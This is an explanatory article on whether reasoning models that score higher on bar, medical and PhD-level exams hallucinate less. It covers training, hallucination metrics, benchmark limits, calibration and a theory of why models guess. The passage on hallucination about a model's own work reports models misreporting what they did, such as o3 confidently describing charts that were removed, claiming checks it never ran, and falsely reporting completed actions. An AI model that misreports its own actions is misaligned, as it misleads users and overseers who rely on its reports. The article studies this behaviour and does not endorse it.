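# Do reasoning models that score higher on professional and PhD-level exams hallucinate less?

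## Reasoning models, hallucination and how hallucination is counted

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers often present them by citing their scores on exams for people, such as the American bar exam, the LSAT (for admission to US law schools), the MCAT (for admission to medical schools), or science questions that people with doctorates find hard. The same models also make things up. For example, they cite court cases that don't exist and confidently give wrong birthdays. Researchers call this hallucination. A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by its supposed source.

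"Reasoning model" and "hallucination rate" each have several meanings, and changing the formula for the hallucination rate can reverse the ranking of two models. It therefore takes care to check whether the newer models, which "reason" before they answer, also invent fewer facts. Many readers infer from the exam results that they do, as people reasonably do with doctors and lawyers.

### How developers build a reasoning model

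Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer collects an enormous body of text and has the model predict each next word. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model assigns a probability to every candidate. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that came next would have received a higher probability. Over trillions of words, the model picks up grammar, style and a great many facts.

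OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) starts from the fact that pretraining text isn't labelled true or false. A model sees examples of fluent language, but none labelled "invalid". When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it acknowledged that the training text included both right and wrong solutions to maths problems, and both consistent and contradictory statements.

A pretrained model continues documents. Given a question, it may write five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To turn it into an assistant, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of conversations in which an assistant answers well. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people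 compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.

Developers train reasoning models with an additional, different kind of reinforcement learning. The model writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that can run to many pages, before it answers. In mathematics or coding, a program can check the answer automatically, and a correct one earns a "verifiable reward". Behaviors that tend to lead to right answers, such as trying another method or rechecking a step, become more frequent without anyone having to show the model how to think. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the training in roughly this way (a system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the description almost word for word.

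The line between reasoning models and ordinary ones has since blurred. GPT-5 still had two main models, a fast one and a reasoning one, and a router that picked between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, or on a user's request such as "think hard about this". By 2026 most leading models reason, and the user or developer sets how much. OpenAI calls this setting reasoning effort, and its card for the preview of GPT-5.6 defines it as "the amount of thinking a model uses to work through a problem". The card plots results as a curve across effort levels instead of giving one score. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 separately at the settings Max, Xhigh and High. Asking whether reasoning models hallucinate less than other models therefore often means comparing two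 settings of one model.

A reader who compares a model's published exam score with its error figure may therefore be comparing the model at maximum effort with the same model at its lowest setting. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, are the best at any effort level. For the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its capability tests at maximum effort and its safety tests at the lowest setting, on the grounds that the vast majority of use happens at that setting. Both choices make sense for their purposes.

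### Where the claim comes from

Exam scores and factual reliability have been reported together since at least the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests designed to trip models up. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave this gain as 19 percentage points and listed results for many exams, including the LSAT at about the 88th percentile. The two figures are consistent if GPT-3.5 scored a little under half on the factuality tests and GPT-4 about two thirds. GPT-4 would then still have failed about a third of the time, and OpenAI warned in both documents that the model "still is not fully reliable".

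GPT-4's bar exam result received much more publicity than the warning. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, a later critique, suggests that perhaps no other ability of the model was as widely publicized. The percentile turned out to be questionable because the comparison group was skewed towards people who had already failed the exam, as Live Science reported in *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*.

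OpenAI's 2023 findings on GPT-4 already gave some reason to judge exam performance and truthfulness separately. The company traced GPT-4's exam ability mainly to pretraining. RLHF, a later stage of training, did not raise exam scores, and OpenAI noted that it lowered them without active effort to prevent this. On TruthfulQA, a public test that pits true answers against false but appealing ones, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 after pretraining and improved greatly after RLHF. But RLHF also damaged the model's calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. An exam score alone therefore seems unlikely to have reflected both of these changes. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model in the present sense, and readers only later applied the inference that higher exam scores mean fewer hallucinations to reasoning models.

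When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it promoted the model as both more expert and less prone to hallucination. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, while GPT-5 felt "like a PhD-level expert". The BBC reported that remark and Altman's promise of fewer hallucinations in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, and noted that Elon Musk had called his company's chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything" a month earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) compares the model to a friend with "PhD-level intelligence" and reports a record score on graduate-level science questions and a large drop in factual errors compared with o3, the company's previous reasoning model.

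In its system card, OpenAI attributes the drop in errors to GPT-5's training, which had reducing hallucinations as one of its aims. It did not write that the higher scores caused the drop. A company that works on exam-type skills and hallucination at the same time will tend to improve both, whether or not either helps the other.

It therefore matters whether the inference is about successive models from one developer or all the models on sale on a given day. The first comparison shows whether errors fell as exam scores rose, and the second shows whether higher scorers hallucinate less. Someone choosing a model needs the second, because a fall in errors over the years does not show whether the higher scorers among current models hallucinate less.

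### False about the world, false to a source, false about itself

A closed-book question is one that a model must answer from memory, without search or supplied documents. OpenAI reports that its staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Kalai, a researcher at the company, and got three different titles in three attempts, all wrong. The answers here are judged against a fact about the world, the dissertation's actual title, which anyone can look up.

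Other questions come with a source. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks how much notice the landlord must give, and the model replies "two months" when the lease doesn't specify a notice period. Even if two months is the rule under local law, the reply is a hallucination about what the lease contains, because it lacks grounding, meaning support in the given source. Definitions that mention only falsehood miss this case. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as "plausible yet incorrect statements", which fits closed-book questions better than questions about a supplied document. Artificial Analysis does check for grounding in one of its tests of legal work. A document that contains a material hallucination, judged against the source documents, gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion.

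A model can also misreport what it has done or can do, for example by claiming it ran a check it never ran or by describing a picture that nobody attached. OpenAI classes most of this as deception, which its GPT-5 card defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. One OpenAI test asks questions about scientific charts with the charts removed. OpenAI reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time. The GPT-6 Astra card also has separate tests for falsely reporting completed actions in coding and for failing to mention that a search tool was unavailable.

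These distinctions get lost easily. In September 2026 The Next Web (2026) reported that the "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2% with OpenAI's new model Astra. The numbers match a line labelled "Internal hallucination benchmark" on OpenAI's launch page. They seem to come from the page's test of misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, on which OpenAI put Astra at about a third of its predecessor's rate. If so, the figure doesn't measure how often the model invents court cases or dissertations, though a newspaper reader would surely assume it does.

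### Counting short answers

Hallucinations are easiest to count on closed-book questions with a short, definite answer. Let C be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, W the share it answers wrongly, and A the share on which it abstains by saying it does not know. Then C + W + A = 1.

Sorting the responses takes some judgment. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the leaderboard, uses a second language model to sort them into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a reliable source counts as not attempted. The arithmetic below groups partly correct answers with abstentions, so A covers every response that is neither correct nor incorrect.

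The wording of the test also affects the measured hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues instruct each model to answer only if it is confident, and add that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Without that instruction, a model would probably attempt more questions and get more of them wrong.

Testers compute at least five different measures from C, W and A, and these can diverge. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A answers 40 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 50. Model B answers 80 correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 8.

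| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C | 40% | 80% | B |
| Overall error rate | W | 10% | 12% | A |
| Errors among attempts | W / (C + W) | 20% | 13% | B |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | W / (1 − C) | 17% | 60% | A |
| Net score (× 100) | C − W | 30 | 68 | B |

Model B answers twice as many questions correctly, but whether it "hallucinates less" depends on which row of the table you compare. Model B is a realistic case. The top entry on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in late 2026 has 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which puts W at about 12%.

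**Accuracy** is the measure closest to an ordinary exam score. It shows how much a model knows, but very little about how the model handles questions it doesn't answer correctly. A model with 40% accuracy could abstain on the other 60% or get them all wrong.

**The overall error rate** is the chance that the model will answer the next question falsely. It suits a user who can look elsewhere when the model abstains. If a librarian correctly answers every question the model leaves open, model A's user ends up with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and model B's user with 88 and 12. However, model A's user has to ask the librarian 50 questions, while model B's user has to ask only 8.

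**Errors among attempts** matter to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have. Model A's answers are wrong one time in five, and model B's about one time in eight. A model that rarely answers can score very well on this measure. If it attempts two easy questions out of a hundred and gets both right, its error rate is zero.

**W / (1 − C)** is the share of false answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Model A failed to answer 60 questions correctly and gave a false answer to 10 of them, while model B failed on only 20 and gave a false answer to 12. Artificial Analysis publishes this measure as the "hallucination rate". It is a fair measure of how readily a model gives a false answer instead of abstaining, but it can mislead badly as a forecast of how many false statements a user will meet. Suppose model A learns 30 of the facts on which it used to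 abstain and changes in no other way. It now has 70 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 20 abstentions. Its users meet the same 10 false answers, yet the measure doubles from 17% to 33% because there are fewer failures to divide by. The two models' figures also rest on different questions, since each model has its own set of failures, and a knowledgeable model is likely to fail on the obscure ones.

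**The net score** subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it is zero when a model is right as often as wrong. One weakness, Jackson and colleagues point out, is that a model that abstained on every question would also score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions. The net score can also hide changes in behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, but the net score barely changed.

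A wrong answer can do far more damage than a right answer does good, so a score might give errors a weight k and be computed as C − kW. With C and W in percentage points, model A then scores 40 − 10k and model B scores 80 − 12k. The cautious model A overtakes model B only when k exceeds 20. Both scores are far below zero by then, since A's reaches zero at k = 4 and B's at about 6.7, so the user would do better with no model at all. For this pair, caution alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer A, unless abstentions lead to something useful, as they did with the librarian.

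The choice of formula changes real figures just as much. In the GPT-5 system card, the "hallucination rate" on SimpleQA, a closed-book test of short factual questions, is the overall error rate W. OpenAI's later breakdown of the result for a small GPT-5 model confirms this: 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% abstentions. That model's hallucination rate is 26% by OpenAI's count, 33% by Artificial Analysis' formula, and 54% as a share of attempts. All three figures are valid, but it is a mistake to compare one model's figure from OpenAI with another's from Artificial Analysis.

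### Counting errors in long answers

Most people do not use chatbots as quiz contestants. They ask for explanations and summaries, and such an answer may contain dozens of factual claims, some true and some false. C, W and A no longer fit, because no single verdict covers the whole answer. Testers use two other measures instead. One is the share of claims that are false:

false claims / all factual claims

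The other is the share of responses with at least one error:

responses containing an error / all responses

The share of responses that contain an error depends on both the share of claims that are false and the number of claims per response. If each claim is false with probability p, independently of the rest, a response with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. By this formula, a model with 2% false claims makes an error in 18% of ten-claim responses and 55% of forty-claim responses. In real answers errors tend to cluster, since one wrong assumption can make a whole paragraph wrong, so the true share is usually lower than the formula gives. Still, a model can have a low error rate per claim and a high one per response. The rate per claim is the relevant one for somebody who wants one date from a long answer, while a lawyer who plans to file the entire document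 needs the rate per response.

OpenAI published both measures for GPT-5, but they do not cover the same errors. The company included minor and major errors in the share of false claims, which it again called the "hallucination rate", but only major errors when it counted responses.

Abstention is harder to detect in a long answer, because a model that is unsure of a date can leave it out and no tester will record that it declined to answer. A model could thus lower its error rate by writing less, or by padding its text with safe and obvious claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, includes a third figure that is a partial safeguard, the average number of correct claims per response. This figure would expose a model that only writes less, but not one that pads its answers.

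Someone or something must also decide which claims are false, and when there are thousands of responses, another model usually does it. For one set of tests in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI had o3 list every relevant factual claim in a response. Another copy of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. For real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used a similar grader with web access and found that it agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. When OpenAI staff looked into the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers had. Still, because the two disagreed on a quarter of the claims, a gap of a point or two between models is weak evidence that one hallucinates less.

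The choice of prompts can matter more than any of this. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI drew its test from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It then counted how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. This test is good for comparing two models on hard cases, but not for estimating how often ChatGPT is wrong in everyday use. OpenAI warns against reading the results that way because it expects the everyday rate to be much lower.

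## What exam scores measure and what they leave out

An exam score is mostly accuracy, the C in the formulas above. Law schools use the LSAT to select students, and licensing boards use their exams to keep unprepared people out of practice. Researchers wrote GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to test models, because existing tests were becoming too easy for them. Nobody designed these exams to measure how often a candidate makes things up, but a high score can still be informative about that, depending on what the questions demand.

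### From the LSAT to Humanity's Last Exam

The LSAT requires almost no outside knowledge. Candidates read a short argument or a longer passage and pick which of five options follows from it, weakens it or states something it assumes. Until 2024 the test also had a section of logic puzzles. GPT-4 scored 163 on a scale from 120 to 180, which put it at the 88th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored 149, at about the 40th. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it reported that the model answered more than 95% of LSAT questions correctly, up from about 70% for GPT-4o. Skill at these questions is relevant to one kind of hallucination, because a model that can tell what a lease implies from what it leaves open should misstate leases less often. It does not help a model recall facts such as the title of someone's dissertation.

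The MCAT tests both reading and recall. Its 230 questions have four options each, and most accompany a passage, often one describing an experiment. Three of the four sections also require prior knowledge of biology, chemistry, physics or psychology. Published model results are less complete for the MCAT, which was not on OpenAI's long list of exams for GPT-4. In *Performance of ChatGPT on the MCAT*, Bommineni and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, did at least as well as the median human test taker. This makes it harder to infer truthfulness from exam scores, since GPT-3.5 also failed more than half of OpenAI's factuality tests.

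Bar exams test rules of law and their application to cases. The version of the Uniform Bar Exam that GPT-4 took had 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two practical tasks in which candidates draft a document from a supplied file. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, above states' pass marks of roughly 260 to 270. The claim that it beat 90% of candidates was more contentious than the score itself. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, by Eric Martínez, compared GPT-4 with several other groups. It placed GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of everyone who took a July exam, and estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers and the 48th percentile of people who passed.

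On the essays alone, GPT-4 scored at about the 42nd percentile of first-time takers and the 15th percentile of those who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems in how the essays were marked, so even these figures are uncertain. Still, GPT-4 looked weakest on the essays, where candidates have to state the rules themselves instead of recognising them in a list. The essays are also the part of the exam most similar to what chatbot users ask for.

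A typical question on the United States Medical Licensing Examination describes a patient's history, examination and test results, and the candidate chooses the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above the pass mark of roughly 60%. A year later, some of the same researchers measured 96% for o1-preview on MedQA, a public collection of questions in the style of the exam. That leaves little room for higher scores, so MedQA can hardly distinguish between later models.

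"PhD-level" usually refers to performance on a test called GPQA Diamond. In *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues had people with or working towards doctorates write four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a question. A GPT-4 system scored 39%. Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that the experts got right and most of the non-experts got wrong.

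OpenAI later recruited people with doctorates to take the GPQA Diamond set, and they averaged about 70%. On a single attempt, o1 scored 77%. OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement reported a record of 88.4%, and Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026. The set has 198 questions, so chance alone moves a score of 90% by about two points either way, and small gaps between the leaders mean very little. Scale Labs, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), no longer treats progress on GPQA as a strong signal, according to its HLE leaderboard.

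HLE was created in response to this crowding at the top. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, about two fifths of them in mathematics. One question is how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Contributors first tried their questions on leading models, and only the questions that the models failed went on to human reviewers. Some 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed.

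The low early scores, 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, were therefore partly a result of the exam's design. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, and the top entry on Scale's leaderboard in late 2026 scored 54.8%. On HLE-Diamond, a variant of the exam, Scale Labs lists a best score of 60.6%, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon third at 53.2%. The human baseline is less certain than for GPQA. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports a score of around 90% for experts in their own fields, but the main results in the HLE paper compare models only with one another.

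Some of the exam's answer key is also doubtful. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's organisers partly replicated this finding and now maintain a corrected version, HLE-Rolling. A model loses a mark for a correct answer when the key is wrong, so the 45 points the leading model missed may not all be errors.

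### Options, blanks and remembered questions

In every exam above except HLE, at least half the marks come from multiple-choice questions, where the candidate only has to recognise the correct answer. If the OpenAI staff who asked a chatbot for Adam Kalai's dissertation title had offered four titles, one of them real, a model that knew a little about his research field might well have picked the right one. Without the list, the same model could use that knowledge to make up a convincing title, but it wouldn't know enough to give the real one.

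Answer options also help expose mistakes in reasoning. If a model calculates 3.7 and the options are 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6, the mismatch shows that it made a mistake, and a reasoning model can go back and look for it. When someone asks the same question in a chat window without listing options, the model gets no such warning.

Then there is guessing. On a four-option test, a candidate who knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest at random should score

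K + (1 − K) / 4

With K at 60%, that comes to 70%. Out of 100 questions, the candidate knows 60, guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 of those right. A second candidate with the same knowledge leaves the 40 blank and scores 60%. The exam ranks the guesser ten points higher, although the guesser gave 30 wrong answers and the second candidate gave none. Net score reverses the order, with 40 for the guesser and 60 for the second candidate. A guesser who can first rule out two options on each of the 40 questions gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

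None of these exams deducts marks for a wrong answer, so candidates do best to guess when they don't know the answer. Developers who train and select models on these scores encourage the same habit. Guessing does little harm in an exam, because everyone understands that a ticked box may be a guess, but a chatbot usually states a guess in the same tone as everything else it writes.

Guessing cannot account for the best results, though. Solving the formula for K gives K = (score − 25%) / 75%. This correction lowers GPT-4's 39% on GPQA to about 19%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94.3% on the Diamond set only to about 92%. HLE is harder to guess on, because three quarters of its questions offer no options to choose from and the rest have at least five. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score a little under 5% overall. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than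 that when HLE launched, which shows how thoroughly the selection process had removed questions that models of that time could answer. The HLE paper cautions against treating small changes near zero as progress.

A model may also score highly because it has already seen some of the questions. Old exam papers are widely available online, and models are pretrained on much of the web. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that GPT-4's training data included a minority of the problems in the exams it used to test the model. It scored each exam with and without those problems and reported the lower result. This is a reasonable precaution, but it only accounts for overlaps that a search can find, and a search may miss a paraphrase of a problem or a forum discussion of it.

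HLE's organisers asked for original questions, removed those a model could answer simply by searching, and kept back a private set to detect overfitting to the public one. Their paper separately lists models released since HLE became public, because developers have had access to the questions. Scale Labs does not publish scores on the private set, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the rise from 3% to 55% would also appear on unseen questions. I guess most of it would, judging by progress on other hard tests, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

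### Confidence on HLE

HLE bears more directly on hallucination than the other exams because it records confidence beside accuracy. Each model gives an answer and states how sure it is, from 0% to 100%. The testers group the answers by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and combine the gaps into a root mean square calibration error:

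calibration error = √( Σ (n / N) × (confidence − accuracy)² )

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. A model that states 90% confidence every time and is right 3% of the time has an error of 87 percentage points. An error of zero means that stated confidence matches accuracy in every group.

The errors were very large at launch. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the exam's original preprint, took them as a sign of hallucination, since the models gave wrong answers with high confidence instead of recognising that a question was beyond them. The way the organisers selected questions probably made this look worse than it was. If a model answers a hundred questions confidently and gets ninety right, a filter that keeps only its failures leaves ten confident mistakes and removes all ninety correct answers.

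The table combines the consortium's results with newer ones from Scale's leaderboard. The names of the three models from 2026 come from a May 2026 table in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is 100 minus accuracy, which is the calibration error a model would have if it claimed complete certainty on every question.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
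|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 80 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| Second place, late 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| First place, late 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |

Calibration error has fallen as scores have risen, but part of that fall is automatic, because the more answers a model gets right, the less its confidence can exceed its accuracy. Measured against the last column, progress is uneven. GPT-5 did much better than a model that always claimed certainty, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did barely better than such a model, although its accuracy was nearly twice GPT-5's.

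Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the second-place entry differ in accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, but their calibration errors are 51 and 20, respectively. Someone choosing between them by exam score would see a tie, although only the second-place entry gives users much help in telling its good answers from its bad ones. The leader is more accurate than both, but its calibration error is almost twice that of the second-place entry.

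Calibration error is not a hallucination rate, however. HLE requires an answer to every question, and a model that gives a wrong answer with 5% confidence has at least indicated that it is probably wrong. In ordinary use, people rarely ask for a confidence score, and a model that can give a reasonable one when asked may still write its answer as if it were certain.

### Right once or right every time

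Most exam results also count a single attempt at each question. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so they can answer the same question differently the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 24, 2026) introduces a test built around this problem.

The test's 544 questions are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The lenient score requires one success in four attempts. The strict score requires a correct answer to every variant in a family on every attempt, or 16 correct answers when each variant is attempted four times.

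The lenient score leaves almost no room for improvement. Kelly and colleagues report 98.5% to 100% for twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports 99.3% to 100% for the twelve best. On the strict score, the twelve representative models range from 18.6% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, but it still made at least one error in roughly ten of the 136 families.

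Those errors are not spread evenly. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. If errors were random, a model with 98% would get sixteen in a row right only 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4% of the time, which suggests that it handles most families reliably and fails repeatedly on a few. Users can learn to anticipate repeated failures more easily than random ones, but asking again may not help.

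The figures do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The designers also preferred failures that would look absurd to the public. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Miscounting mugs is a different weakness from inventing a court case, and a model could stop doing one but still do the other.

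To test consistency on questions closer to everyday use, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the responses to 22 of the questions by hand (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, 2026). The topics ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the sensitive topics. In a handful of cases, though, a chatbot's answers clearly changed in substance over time, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Other answers presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

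With 22 questions, this is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. Full Fact sensibly scores consistency separately from factuality, which includes avoiding hallucination. A model that gives the same wrong birthday a hundred times is consistent but hallucinates every time. A model can also be inconsistent without saying anything false, for example by abstaining one day and answering correctly the next. If it gives two different birthdays for one person, at least one must be wrong, so asking again is an easy way to expose some hallucinations, though a repeated answer may still be false.

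### What better scores do contribute

Exam results are still relevant to hallucination. A model that has reliably learned a fact is less likely to make it up. Many false statements also come from bad inference, such as a botched unit conversion or a legal rule applied to the wrong party, rather than from missing knowledge. Training that improves chemistry or logic should remove some of these errors. High accuracy also limits how often a model can be wrong. If it answers 95% of a set of questions correctly, it can be wrong on at most 5% of them, even if it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer.

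Exam performance and factual knowledge seem to go together among the top models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 both on HLE-Diamond and in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. This gives some support to the popular inference that models with higher exam scores hallucinate less, but the support is limited because both results measure only accuracy.

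The ceiling also applies only to questions like those in the exam. Examiners need questions with settled answers, and outside HLE they mostly draw on subjects that universities teach and many textbooks cover. A model's better chemistry helps a student who asks how a standard reaction works, but it may not help a historian who wants the date of a minor official's letter. A high chemistry score also doesn't indicate whether the model will admit that it doesn't know the date.

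## Why models guess when they do not know

A language model is likely to invent a fact such as the date of a minor official's letter, because very few documents in its training text, perhaps none, mention the date, and it can't be worked out from the rest. The best-known theory of hallucination starts from facts like this. Three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published it in September 2025 as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). They argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to making things up, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

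### Writing as a test of judgment

To write only true things, a model must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise with an imaginary quiz on plausible statements, each either valid or an error. Half the items are valid statements, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in the kind of text the model learns from. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to answer the quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The model's answer is "valid" if that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and "invalid" otherwise.

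The theorem then links writing to judging:

error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − V/E − δ

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model writes an error. V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a rough measure of calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements it rates above the threshold and how often such statements really occur. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave the whole group too much or too little probability could improve its predictions by rescaling the group's probabilities. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it doesn't depend on the model having read something false.

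Suppose, for example, that the training text does not include a certain person's birthday. There are 365 possible statements, one valid and 364 wrong. With nothing to favor one date over another, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore labels all of them invalid, which is right for the half of the quiz made up of errors and wrong for the valid half, so its quiz error rate is 1/2. No statement passes the threshold, so δ is zero and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model writes a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

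The proof covers two kinds of quiz mistake. The first is rating an error above the threshold. The model then gives that error at least twice the weight it has in the quiz, which explains the factor of 2. The second is rating valid statements below the threshold. The total probability the model gives to its low-rated statements must still be roughly right, and the few valid ones among them can hold very little of it, so most of it goes to errors.

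Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI compares this to sorting photos of pets. With enough examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples would teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its photo.

### Facts that appear once

The number of such gaps depends on the training text, and Kalai and colleagues estimate it with a method that Alan Turing devised. If a birdwatcher's notebook lists 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday entries in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further birthday questions of the same kind will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A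 model that answers those questions will get nearly all of them wrong.

The full bound has some corrections, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, leaving a lower bound of about 19% minus δ. With a million examples, they subtract over 12 points together. The usual summary, that such a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, rounds the result and assumes a very large training set.

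The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others are missing from it. The model may still know every fact that appears once.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations where they set the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Hallucination started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with that share. These results support the mathematics well, but nobody can neatly count the facts in the text used to train commercial models.

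Some hallucinations have other causes. Books and articles are mentioned repeatedly on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other articles, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store exact titles less reliably than an ordinary database filled from the same text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds cases in which a model takes a shortcut to a wrong answer even though it correctly answers separate closed-book questions about the relevant facts.

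Counting letters is another example. When the researchers asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as a few chunks instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counted one by spelling the word out in its chain of thought. But reasoning can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training data, so a developer could greatly improve a model's reasoning without narrowing this kind of gap in its knowledge.

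### One point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know"

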